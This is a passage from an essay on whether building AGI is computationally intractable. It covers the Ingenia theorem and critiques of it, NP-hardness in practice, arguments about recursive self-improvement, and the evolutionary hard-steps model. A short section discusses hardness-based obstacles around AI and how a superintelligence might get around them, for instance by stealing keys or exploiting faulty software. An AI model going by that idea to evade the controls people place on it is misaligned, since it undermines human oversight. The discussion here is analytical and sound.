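The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, a version of the one that Hirahara proved NP-hard with his encrypted examples. The solver can sample labelled strings of n bits, knows that one of two cases is true, and has to decide which. In the first, some efficient program of at most k bits always gives the right label. In the second, no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)). Here δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to the function δ(n) above. If δ is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the margin in the second case is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is far smaller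 than 1/n², or 10⁻⁸. So in the second case, no program of the permitted length has a non-negligible advantage over a coin toss.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe Perfect-vs-Chance as "somewhat unnatural" and say that it has no special connection to human cognition.

They then suppose that some fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning. Anyone who had M could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

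1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels 0 and 1 as the two possible behaviours. Set K equal to k.
2. Run M on examples from the source and obtain an algorithm A.
3. Test A on new examples and count how many labels it gets right.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and keep the algorithm with the highest score.
5. If that algorithm clearly does better than chance, answer that the first case is true. Otherwise, answer that the second is.

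Suppose M has to succeed once in a hundred runs, and success means getting 51 per cent of labels right. In the first case, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 per cent. With a million new examples per test, an algorithm that is right 51 per cent of the time will almost certainly score above 50.5 per cent, and one that is only guessing will almost certainly score below. In the second case, every algorithm M produces is in effect guessing, because no program of the permitted length can do better. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer.

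The numbers of runs and tests needed grow only polynomially with n, so the whole procedure is fast if M is fast. It would then be a fast randomised algorithm for Perfect-vs-Chance. Because that problem is NP-hard, every problem in NP would also have a fast randomised algorithm. Nobody has disproved this, but complexity theorists think it very unlikely, and if they are right, no fast M exists.

Like Hirahara's theorem, this result is about computing time. Van Rooij and colleagues write that scaling up would take an astronomical number of samples as well as an astronomical amount of time, but a learner with unlimited computing time would need only a modest number of samples.

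### Decoys

The theorem seems to conflict with the existence of AI systems that converse fluently. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that developers build every such system in a limited time, using either a fast method or a slow one stopped early. Since no fast method solves AI-by-Learning, they conclude that the resulting systems cannot be even approximately human-like. They call these systems "decoys" because they look like minds and mislead scientists who study them as if they were.

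On this view, a system appears human-like only as long as nobody tests it rigorously. The authors cite research in which apparent similarities to humans disappeared under stricter tests, and a finding that sudden jumps in the abilities of larger models often resulted from the choice of metric. They also complain that AI researchers treat any improvement on the previous best score as if it meant the system was accurate. They expect claims of human-likeness to keep being made and refuted as long as the field ignores the theorem.

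Their main concern is cognitive science. They oppose "makeism", their name for the view that building a mind is sufficient, or even necessary, to explain it. In a related paper, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest argue that psychology's weak theoretical foundations and the enthusiasm for AI "make for a perfect storm". One can share this concern without accepting the theorem. A system that behaves like a person may work quite differently inside, so its success would not by itself explain how people think.

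The authors extend their conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception, which they consider general enough to be as hard to learn as a whole mind. They add that building a mind in parts would not avoid the problem. If developers could quickly build and assemble every part, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem rules out. So either building some part or assembling the parts must be intractable. This reasoning is valid, but it relies on the theorem being true of human minds.

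They also say that AI systems will be "wrong in exponentially many situations", which is a much weaker claim than it sounds. There are about 10³⁰ situations of 100 bits. An algorithm that was wrong in one situation in a billion would be wrong in about 10²¹ of them, and that number would grow exponentially with n, yet hardly anyone would see a mistake. They need the stronger conclusion that existing systems are no better than chance by any non-negligible margin, which is much harder to reconcile with experience.

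### Two meanings of D

Guerzhoy circulated a critique of the proof in 2024 and published it in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. He traces the error to the symbol D. It stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a fast randomised program can sample from, even one that does not otherwise resemble human behaviour.

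The difference between the two meanings matters at step 2 of the procedure, which runs the learning method, M, on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance. If M solves Ingenia's problem, it can learn from examples of human behaviour. But the examples in step 2 come from a different source, such as Hirahara's encrypted strings, and M may fail on them without contradicting the assumption that it works on human data. A proof that no method can learn from every possible source therefore doesn't show that no method can learn from human behaviour.

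The appendix to the proof avoids this gap by requiring M to work "regardless of the distribution". The argument is then valid, but it is no longer about human behaviour. It shows that no fast method can learn every efficiently computable rule from examples. Guerzhoy points out that theorists have long known this, citing Valiant's 1984 paper on learning.

The theorem could be read as a worst-case analysis of AI-by-Learning, which is a standard kind of analysis in complexity theory. However, the worst case is taken over different sources of data, and Ingenia has only one source. That source may be easy to learn from, just as a particular satisfiability (SAT) formula may be easy to solve although SAT is NP-complete.

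The theorem's assumption also seems too weak to support a claim about one source. The assumption is that NP problems are hard in the worst case, but they could still be easy in typical cases. Theorists have shown that if NP problems were easy in typical cases, then for any fixed source of strings that a fast program can sample from, some fast method could learn every rule that a small circuit can compute. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would therefore probably need a stronger assumption, such as the existence of one-way functions, and a reason to think that human behaviour is like the output of a cryptographic code.

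Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Psychologists arguing against using AI systems in place of human participants in experiments still cited their paper in 2026 to support the claim that such systems are decoys. In his taxonomy of sceptical arguments, published the same year, Guerzhoy again wrote that the proof establishes something other than its headline claim, though he credited van Rooij and colleagues with making their argument precise enough for others to find the flaw.

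### The same proof for photographs

Guerzhoy illustrates the flaw with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "situation" with "photograph" and "behaviour" with "label", every step of the proof remains the same. The proof would then show that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable, but developers have successfully trained neural networks to do this since 2012.

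Guerzhoy concludes that either the formal problem fails to capture what it means for a task to be intractable, or the proof is flawed, or people learned to classify ImageNet even though the task is intractable. The last option is remote but possible, because success at one size doesn't strictly refute a claim about how difficulty grows with size. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that AI-by-Learning may be solvable for trivially simple situations, so they could say that the photographs are too small for the difficulty to appear.

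A simpler task rules this out. Suppose images are labelled by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would imply that this task is intractable too. But a learner that calculates each image's average brightness can find the dividing line from a modest number of examples. The work grows only in proportion to the size of the image, so the task stays easy however large n becomes.

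Recognising photographs is a narrow skill, whereas human cognition is general, and this difference may well affect how hard each is to learn. But it doesn't answer the objection, because the proof doesn't use generality or any other property of human cognition, so it can't explain why learning one would be intractable and learning the other would not.

### A program that always says the same thing

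The low bar makes it possible to test whether the theorem's conclusion is true of human behaviour. The chance level is the probability that a behaviour picked at random is human-like. If some behaviours suit more situations than others, the one that suits the most must be human-like more often than chance. A program can therefore do better than chance by doing the same thing in every situation.

Suppose each behaviour is a typed reply of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters. Nearly all of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies are gibberish, so the chance level is practically zero. Suppose also that a person might reasonably reply "I don't know" in 5 per cent of situations. A program that always prints "I don't know" is then human-like 5 per cent of the time. If n is 1,000 and ε(n) is 1/n, the program only needs to exceed the chance level by 0.1 of a percentage point, so it solves AI-by-Learning. Anyone could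 find this program by looking through a few hundred examples for a common reply.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trick fails on the instances that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard. In Hirahara's construction the label is a secret random bit, so a program that always answers 1 is right exactly half the time. A short program can't find any simple regularities in these sources, whereas ordinary human behaviour is full of them.

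Van Rooij and colleagues could set a higher standard, since nobody would accept a program that always says "I don't know" as an AGI. But they argue that properly human-like behaviour must be intractable to learn because even barely human-like behaviour is. With real human behaviour, the claim about barely human-like behaviour is false, so the claim about properly human-like behaviour would need its own proof. Guerzhoy makes a more general version of this point. He accepts that van Rooij and colleagues simplified Ingenia's problem in some ways, but points out that they never proved they hadn't made it harder in others, so the theorem doesn't give a lower limit on the difficulty of the real task.

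### The limit on memory

The proof also depends on how short the program has to be. If a situation takes n bits to describe, Gaussian elimination makes Hirahara's examples easy for any learner whose program may be slightly longer than n bits. For a million-bit situation, that is about 125 kilobytes. The instances behind the Ingenia theorem are hard only because K, the limit on the program's length, is considerably smaller than n. That is an odd restriction to place on an AI developer. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves mention networks with tens of millions of parameters, and they say that Ingenia can buy more memory when necessary.

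This defect is easier to repair than the confusion about D. The theorems about learning to predict RSA-encrypted messages don't depend on keeping the program short. If the examples were such messages, Ingenia's problem would remain intractable even with a large K, though the proof would need a stronger assumption than the original does. It would also still need to connect encrypted messages with human behaviour.

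### What a repair would need

Guerzhoy thinks someone could in principle try to reduce a known hard problem to learning from real human data. They would first have to define "human-like" mathematically, because a reduction has to turn every instance of the hard problem into examples that fit the definition. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D only in words, as the distribution of what people do in different situations.

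Any adequate definition would rule out many distributions in advance and give a learner something to exploit. If the situations include photographs, they have the statistical structure of natural images. If the behaviours include chess moves, they mostly follow the rules of chess. People's sentences mostly follow the grammar of some language. The paper doesn't prove that human behaviour is so varied that D is almost arbitrary anyway, though Guerzhoy would find such a proof very interesting.

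He notes that both the paper and van Rooij herself stress that D is not completely arbitrary, because a fast program has to be able to sample from it. This restriction can make learning much easier. Blanc, Koch and colleagues proved that there is a class of rules that takes exponentially many examples to learn if the examples can come from any distribution, but only polynomial time if a fast program can generate them. But the restriction doesn't exclude Hirahara's encrypted examples, since a fast program generates those too, or even sources of random gibberish, so it is far from enough to single out human behaviour.

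A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias. The original proof doesn't have to, because a learning method that must work for every distribution D can't benefit from being suited to one of them. A proof about human data would have to show that no fast method has an inductive bias suited to that data.

### Can people carry out any computation?

The most promising way to connect the theorem with human behaviour is to argue that people can carry out any computation, since a person with pen, paper and enough time can follow the instructions of any program. Human behaviour would then include computations that nobody can learn from examples. Van Rooij and colleagues mention people's ability to follow any program when they explain why Ingenia's programming language should be powerful, but they don't use it to defend their choice of D.

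Suppose a woman memorises a secret key and uses it to work out an answer of 0 or 1 to any string of bits she is given. If the code is secure, nobody who sees only the strings and her answers can learn to predict her answers. Her answers are human behaviour, and a short program with the key built in would reproduce them perfectly. This seems to be the kind of source that the theorem requires.

However, Ingenia doesn't have to succeed in every situation. Suppose one situation in a thousand involves a secret code, and an algorithm tosses a coin in those situations but behaves like a human in all the others. It is then human-like 99.95 per cent of the time. Ingenia's task would be intractable only if unlearnable behaviour were so common that no algorithm could meet the required standard without getting some of it right. Because that standard is so low, unlearnable behaviour would have to make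 up nearly all of human behaviour.

One could reply by looking only at the situations that involve secret codes. Guerzhoy objects that anyone can make learning impossible by choosing a suitable part of the data. For example, a person might encrypt messages with a one-time pad, which is a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the pad, the encrypted messages are unpredictable, but this tells us nothing about intelligence, because other people can't predict them either and we don't regard that as a failure of human-level cognition. The reply would need a set of behaviours that are unlearnable and also matter for general intelligence.

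However, if the situation includes a written key and a description of the code along with the string, a program only has to follow these instructions and doesn't have to discover the rule from the woman's answers. Many of the computations that people perform at school or at work come with such instructions. Following unfamiliar instructions is a demanding general skill, but the cryptographic theorems don't show that it is hard to learn.

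The difficulty of learning also depends on whether the data include people's working. Human working memory is small, so people usually write down intermediate results during long computations. Suppose a man has a secret list of positions in 1,000-bit strings and reports, for each string, whether those positions contain an odd number of 1s. *The subset parity learning problem* discusses a proof that gradient-based learning can't solve this kind of task in polynomial time from the strings and answers alone. Gaussian elimination can, and so can a network whose starting weights are chosen to imitate it.

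Now suppose that the man goes through the string from left to right and writes down after each position whether the count so far is odd or even. What he writes changes only when he reaches a 1 at a position on his list, so a learner can tell whether each position that contains a 1 is on the list. The learner can then find the whole list by simple record-keeping, whereas ordinary gradient-based learning fails at the task without these intermediate results. If the strings are random, each example settles about half of the positions. After 20 examples, there is only about a one in a thousand chance that any position remains unsettled.

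Guerzhoy adds that instead of carrying out arbitrary algorithms, people may use only algorithms that are already known, or ones close to them. If the training data also contained computer code for all of these, learning to imitate their results would probably be tractable. He acknowledges that no existing code produces human-like behaviour in general, and nobody has shown that anyone could write it. But the human computations known to be complicated enough for cryptography, such as encryption itself, probably do have code that a learner could find and copy.

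None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable. People may rely on some hidden procedure that never appears in their words or actions and is as hard to infer as a cryptographic key. Kosoy suspects something similar about the human brain. But this would require evidence that such a procedure exists, and people's ability to follow arbitrary instructions isn't such evidence.

### What the theorem does establish

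The theorem shows that, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm, each fast learning method fails on at least one source that a short and efficient program can predict. This holds even if the data are perfect and the method only has to do slightly better than chance. As stated, the theorem covers methods that must find a program within a given length.

This is enough to refute one argument for optimism about AGI, which is that because the mind is a kind of computation, a learner with enough human data and a reasonable amount of computing time is bound to reproduce it. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to reject this argument, because a source of data can be fully computable, and even very simple for someone who knows the rule, when no feasible method can learn it. They are also right that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them on this point.

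"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" goes beyond its Ingenia theorem when it concludes that AGI is infeasible. That conclusion would require showing that human behaviour is one of the data sources that no fast method can learn. Optimists have no proof that some fast method can learn it. Either proof would need facts about human behaviour that the theorem doesn't contain.

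## Would a hardness theorem limit what can be built in practice?

If someone proved that the AGI design problem is NP-hard, and P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method would solve every instance of it exactly. But people routinely find good solutions to large instances of NP-hard problems, such as planning delivery routes. We could not infer from the theorem alone whether designing an AGI is similarly manageable in practice or infeasible, like breaking a strong code.

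### How people solve NP-hard problems

Gwern Branwen's *Complexity no Bar to AI* collects examples of NP-hard problems that computers have solved exactly or almost exactly. The first two in this table are planning problems that Rintanen translated into satisfiability (SAT) formulas in 2012.

| Problem | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Airport planning | 1.12 million variables, 108 million conditions | Proof that no plan exists within 65 time steps |
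| Satellite planning | 19.9 million variables, 70 million conditions | A plan |
| Travelling salesman | 85,900 cities | The shortest tour |
| Travelling salesman, world tour | 1,904,711 cities | A tour within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest, by 2007 |

The number of possible true/false assignments for the satellite formula has about six million digits, yet the planner found a solution without undoing a single choice. The airport result is perhaps more impressive, because it required ruling out every combination.

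SAT solvers can do this because they learn from dead ends. Suppose a solver sets A to true and D to false, and finds that this leads to a contradiction whatever the other variables are. It then adds the condition "not A or D", which rules out a quarter of all combinations. With enough short conditions like this, it never has to check the combinations one by one.

The size of a formula is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. For random formulas in which every condition mentions three variables, solvers have the most trouble when there are about 4.3 conditions per variable. Near that ratio, they can fail to solve a formula with only a thousand variables. With half as many conditions per variable, they quickly satisfy much larger formulas.

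An exact solution for 85,900 cities is possible because a solver can prove that a tour is the shortest without checking every other tour. Every tour enters and leaves each city, so its length is at least half the total of the two shortest roads at every city. Suppose four cities are the corners of a 3 km by 4 km rectangle. The two shortest roads at each city add up to 7 km, so every tour is at least half of 4 × 7, or 14 km. Driving round the edge takes exactly 14 km, so no tour is shorter. Real solvers use more elaborate lower bounds, which can also show that a tour is close to the shortest when the shortest is unknown. On a journey of 10,000 km, an error of 0.0474 per cent would be less than 5 km.

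Exponential growth also does little harm if it only becomes serious at sizes nobody needs. No delivery driver visits 85,900 addresses on one trip.

People can also change the task. A warehouse robot may navigate less well than a person, but Gwern points out that its owners can put lines or barcodes on the floor. Blum and Rivest similarly replaced their three-node network with one that was easier to train.

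### Problems that stay hard

Some NP-hard problems are hard to solve even approximately. Suppose a traveller wants to visit 100 cities by air as cheaply as possible, and every flight costs either $1 or $1 million. A tour that uses only $1 flights costs $100, and any other tour costs more than $1 million. A method that always found a tour at most a thousand times as expensive as the cheapest would have to find a $100 tour whenever one exists. Deciding whether such a tour exists is NP-complete, so no fast method can offer this guarantee for every number of cities unless P = NP.

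Distances on a map can't behave like this, because going straight from one city to another is never longer than going through a third. That constraint makes the problem much easier to approximate. A fast method is guaranteed to find a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest, and in practice solvers do far better.

SAT has a similar limit. If each condition mentions three different variables, only one of the eight combinations of their values violates it. Setting every variable by a coin toss therefore meets 87.5 per cent of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing even 88 per cent is NP-hard, including when all the conditions can be met at once.

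NP-hardness doesn't ensure the average-case hardness that cryptography needs. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman based a code on the NP-complete problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. The receiver's secret list was an easy one, such as 2, 3, 7, 14, in which each number is larger than all the earlier ones combined. To make 17, one has to take the 14 and then the 3. The public list disguised this pattern, but in 1982 Adi Shamir found a fast way to undo the disguise.

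By contrast, nobody has shown that factoring numbers into primes is NP-hard, yet the RSA system, which depends on this problem, has resisted attack by ordinary computers since the 1970s when its keys are long enough. So a proof that a problem is NP-hard is neither necessary nor sufficient for the problem to be useful in cryptography.

How hard a problem is in practice depends largely on whether a near miss helps the solver. If an attacker guesses 255 bits of a 256-bit key correctly, a good cipher still produces gibberish, so the attacker can't tell that the guess was close. In the travelling salesman problem, a tour with one bad detour is only slightly too long, and swapping a few roads may fix it. It also helps if a problem divides into parts that barely affect one another, because they can be solved separately. Cryptographers try to remove both kinds of help by making every bit of the output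 depend on every bit of the key. For most other problems, theorists have no general way to predict how much these features will help, so people find out by trying.

### What kind of problem is AGI design?

The theorem by Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets applies to approximate answers too, because in its hard instances even a predictor slightly better than guessing is hard to find. But those instances are artificial, and an AGI designer may never face anything like them.

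Engineering may be a better comparison. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that people design engines and processors even though they could never try every possible design. Someone who didn't know this might well guess that designing a modern processor was intractable. The commenter called such successes at least weak evidence that other design problems are manageable too. They are only weak evidence about AGI, because engineers can design and test many parts of a processor separately, and general intelligence may not separate into parts as easily.

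The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that AI and other advances have brought us to "Optiland", where we get most of the benefits of P = NP while our codes remain unbreakable. This is possible because the problems people want to solve often have a structure that ciphers lack. Fortnow's claim is a judgement about technology, and he doesn't apply it to the design of AGI. But if he is right, an NP-hardness proof would be weak evidence that a useful goal is out of reach.

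Fortnow also warns that a fast algorithm for a search problem need not do any searching. One NP-complete problem is to determine whether a network contains a group of k members who are all connected to one another. Fortnow describes an imaginary algorithm that calculates a list of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the network and reports that such a group exists if two numbers at prime positions in the list are far enough apart. The algorithm doesn't work, but a proof that P ≠ NP must rule out every strange method of this kind. A proof of Kosoy's conjecture would have to do the same, because she describes AGI design as a search through a space of programs, and a designer might not have to search that space at all.

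### Gwern's argument

Gwern mainly considers what AIs could do once they exist. He reconstructs an argument that they would change little because most important tasks are NP-hard or worse. On this argument, even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and the slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.

He considers every step of this argument questionable or false. He answers the first step partly with the solved SAT formulas and long tours, which show that NP-hard tasks are often manageable in practice. He also quotes Aaronson's observation that robots would not have to solve arbitrary NP problems to defeat humanity, but would only need better imperfect heuristics than ours.

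Gwern uses chess to argue against the claim that small advantages bring small rewards. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was about 2882, and in 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent in a single game. If we treat this as its chance of winning each game, it would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches, even though both players face the same rapidly growing number of possible positions.

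A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) uses chess to support the opposite conclusion. Its author finds it very plausible that designing machines has the same diminishing returns as chess. If intelligence increases at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, after time T it has grown roughly in proportion to T log T, which is barely faster than linear growth. The two arguments are compatible, because a chess program may still beat every human even if each improvement takes more effort than the last.

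Gwern also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors. Better code and specialised hardware can make a program many times faster, and a powerful agent can acquire thousands or millions of times as much computing power. But these gains barely help against exponential growth, so this is a weak reply to Kosoy's conjecture. A stronger reply would be that AGI design has some structure that makes an exponential search unnecessary.

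### Naam's arithmetic

Gwern's main opponent is Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears*, Naam argued against a scenario in which AIs design better AIs in rapid succession and become vastly more intelligent than people. If designing intelligence is an "N²" problem, he reasoned, an AI twice as intelligent as the entire team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

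This figure assumes that designing a mind of intelligence I takes work proportional to I², and that designers work at a rate proportional to their own intelligence. If the team's intelligence is 1 and the AI's is 2, the AI does twice as much work as the team did in the same time. Since the work required grows as the square of intelligence, twice the work produces a mind √2, or about 1.41, times as intelligent as the AI.

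The team has already produced a mind of intelligence 2, so the AI should produce a successor of 2 × 1.41, or about 2.83, which is 141 per cent of its own level. It would produce a successor of intelligence 1.41, about 70 per cent of its own level, if the team's work had been enough only for a mind of intelligence 1. ChickenOfDoom, Drachefly and other commenters discussed the mistake on Reddit, and one explained that Naam had divided by √2 instead of multiplying by it. Gwern objects more simply that the AI could always copy itself and get a successor 100 per cent as intelligent.

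But the corrected figure doesn't imply runaway growth. In a later post, Naam presented a reader's spreadsheet in which an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. He reported that progress levels off with almost any difficulty that grows faster than linearly. The table below continues the calculation for a difficulty of I², under different assumptions about how the designers work. "Resources" means time or computing power.

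| Designer | Same resources, each design from scratch | Same resources, each design improves on the last | Resources double each time, each design from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second AI | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4 |
| Third AI | 3.36 | 5.09 | 8 |
| Fourth AI | 3.67 | 6.80 | 16 |
| Long run | Levels off at 4 | Rises by almost 2 each time | Doubles each time |

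Progress levels off only if every AI has the same resources and starts again from scratch. Gwern disputes the assumption of fixed resources, since an AI that needs more computing power for the next step may be able to get it. He adds that growth doesn't have to continue forever to matter. Even in the least favourable case, the AIs end up almost four times as intelligent as the whole team that built the first one. He compares this with humans, who have 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as cats. He thinks each extra neuron probably added less than the one before, but humans still came to dominate the planet.

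Naam's argument gives no reason to think that creating the first AGI is intractable, because it assumes that a human team has already built an AI more intelligent than the team. Complexity theorists would call a difficulty that grows as I² tractable, because it is polynomial. Naam suggested that the difficulty might instead grow exponentially, like the running time of the best known exact methods for the travelling salesman problem, but he didn't derive this from a theorem.

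Naam's more recent case, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), relies on measurements instead. He estimates that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the nonprofit METR later guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in progress at the AI company Anthropic.

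### Hardness as a basis for judging AI

Keith Adams, of the investment firm Pebblebed, has much more faith than Gwern in complexity theory as a guide to what AI can do. In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, he argues that nobody has defined intelligence precisely enough to prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. Hardness does have such a definition, and it applies to every possible program, however clever. Adams suggests using hard problems to build obstacles around AI, as cryptographers use them to protect messages. He also expects AIs to run into naturally occurring hard problems everywhere, as people do.

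Adams's best evidence is the comparison with cryptography. Even the LessWrong commenter who cited engines and processors expects some codes to withstand a superintelligence, but doubts that this would restrict the superintelligence much, because it could get what it wanted without breaking them. Gwern makes a similar point about the US National Security Agency, which has got around encryption by intercepting computers in the post, stealing keys and exploiting faulty software. A hard problem is only an effective obstacle if there is no way around it, and complexity theory can't guarantee that. Adams himself says he has no exact method for turning cryptography into AI safety.

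He is less convincing about natural problems. His examples are the travelling salesman problem, SAT, and choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. All three are NP-hard, but people still solve them well enough for many practical purposes. Solvers handle very large instances of the first two, and for the third, a fast method can get within any chosen percentage of the best value.

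If Adams is right that intelligence has no technical definition, nobody can prove that designing an AGI is NP-hard, because the proof would need a precise measure of intelligence. He overstates the difficulty, since Legg and Hutter's measure is precise enough to support theorems. But he could fairly answer that a theorem about their measure might not apply to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

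## If design is intractable, how did evolution produce human intelligence, and could it be copied?

Evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived on Earth. If each creature counts as one guess, evolution has made at most about 2¹³³ guesses, too few to find even a particular 200-bit string by brute force. So if designing an AGI takes time exponential in the length of its program, as Kosoy conjectured, it seems that evolution should have failed.

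In *Computation complexity of AGI design*, Kosoy answers that evolution succeeded by extraordinary luck. In an infinite universe, even a very improbable event happens on infinitely many planets. Because of an observation selection effect, observers can only find themselves on planets where observers arose, however unlikely that was. If she is right, the existence of people is no evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

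### What our existence is evidence for

A commenter referred Kosoy to Shulman and Bostrom's paper, which she had not read. She then added a note to her essay calling the essay's own treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". She wasn't satisfied with the paper either, because it doesn't use updateless decision theory. She hoped to publish an analysis that did, and expected it to support her conclusion.

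Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In "Hard Intelligence", no such path exists, and intelligence evolves by luck on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. In both scenarios, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

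Whether our existence favours one of these scenarios depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. One of them knows all this and sees that her room is among the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA)** tells her to reason as if she were a random member of some class of observers, such as all the people in the rooms. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only one person in a hundred is. Heads is therefore 100 times as likely as tails.
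- **The self-indication assumption (SIA)** adds that her existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails starts out 100 times as likely because it creates 100 times as many people. Her room number cancels this advantage, so heads and tails are equally likely.

Kosoy's answer is still tenable under SSA. If the reference class is all intelligent beings that evolved, then in both scenarios every member finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved, so our existence doesn't help us choose between them. Under SIA, her answer is almost certainly wrong. Non-hard Intelligence produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us, so our existence multiplies its odds against Hard Intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars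 against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false.

Many people are suspicious of drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives some probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must become certain that there are. Those who reject SIA for such reasons need to look at the details of evolutionary history.

### The hard-steps model

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of human evolution to argue about how long intelligence usually takes to evolve. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star, so he found it striking that the two figures were so close. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet.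 Carter preferred the explanation that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a planet stays habitable. It would then hardly ever evolve, and the few exceptions would have to fit into the time available.

It implies that our evolution included at least one hard step, which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines as a step that is unlikely to happen within the time available.

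Shulman and Bostrom quote an illustration by the economist Robin Hanson. People have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about those who succeed. In a typical success, the two easy locks take almost no time, and the three hard ones take about a quarter of an hour each. Nobody could tell from these times which lock was the hardest. Even a lock that took a million years on average would look the same, because anyone who took much longer than a quarter of an hour to pick it would probably have run out of time.

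The same reasoning gives a formula for the dates of hard steps. An event with a tiny and constant chance per year is equally likely to fall anywhere in the habitable period. If n such events have to happen in order, and all of them do, their dates are like n points placed at random on a line. On average, the points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, gives the expected date of step m as

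t(m) = m × t_h / (n + 1),

where t_h is the length of the habitable period.

Suppose the Earth is habitable for a total of 5.6 billion years, with 1.1 billion left before the oceans evaporate. If the appearance of humans was the last hard step, the time left should be about one of the n + 1 equal parts. Dividing 5.6 by 1.1 gives about 5.1, so n is about 4. This table compares the expected dates of four steps with some popular candidates, using evidence from Watson and from *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025).

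| Step | Expected date | Candidate | Early evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 billion years ago | Origin of life | 3.7 billion years ago |
| 2 | 2.3 billion years ago | Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | Traces of oxygen up to 2.9 billion years ago |
| 3 | 1.1 billion years ago | Complex cells (eukaryotes) | Fossils from about 1.65 billion years ago |
| 4 | 20 million years ago | Humans | Geologically recent |

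The fit is loose, but random dates can easily differ from their averages by this much. The estimate of four is also uncertain. With Carter's original figure of 10 billion years, the best estimate is one step. Watson points out that some steps may have had to wait for slow changes in the atmosphere and climate. If these delays add up to 1.5 billion years, his estimate falls to between two and three steps.

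The timing is better evidence against a large number of hard steps. If n hard steps all happen within the 5.6 billion years, the probability that they are complete after 4.5 billion is (4.5/5.6)ⁿ. This is 42 per cent for four steps and about 21 per cent for seven, but only about one in three billion for a hundred. We can therefore be fairly sure that intelligence didn't depend on hundreds of hard steps. But the formula doesn't limit how unlikely each step was, so the dates are compatible with a single step of any difficulty.

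### An easy module and a hard module

Kosoy thought the most intuitive place for the hard step was between a chimp-like ancestor and humans, but the timing looked wrong to her. Suppose the step could happen only in an animal as clever as a chimpanzee, and such animals had existed for 10 million years. By her figures, trees will be gone from the Earth in 600 million years. If the step was equally likely at any time during those 610 million years, the chance of it coming in the first 10 million was less than 2 per cent.

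To avoid this problem, she supposed that human intelligence consists of an easy module, E, which ordinary natural selection can improve, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the Levin complexity. She imagined that they evolved like this:

1. An early version of the easy module, E1, evolved alongside a crude substitute for H, which she called h. It was a rough rule of thumb that worked in a narrow range of situations.
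2. H appeared by sheer luck and took over from h.
3. Natural selection rapidly turned E1 into its modern form, E2.

The rapid change from apes to humans is then the third stage. The animals in which H appeared needed only E1 and h, which could be much older, so they didn't have to be nearly human already. Kosoy looked for a recent development that H might have depended on, and the best candidate she found was hands, which she dated to 100 million years ago. The chance of a random step falling in the first 100 million of 700 million years is about 14 per cent. She judged this not low enough to rule out her account, especially since mass extinctions every 100 million years or so make a much longer wait unlikely.

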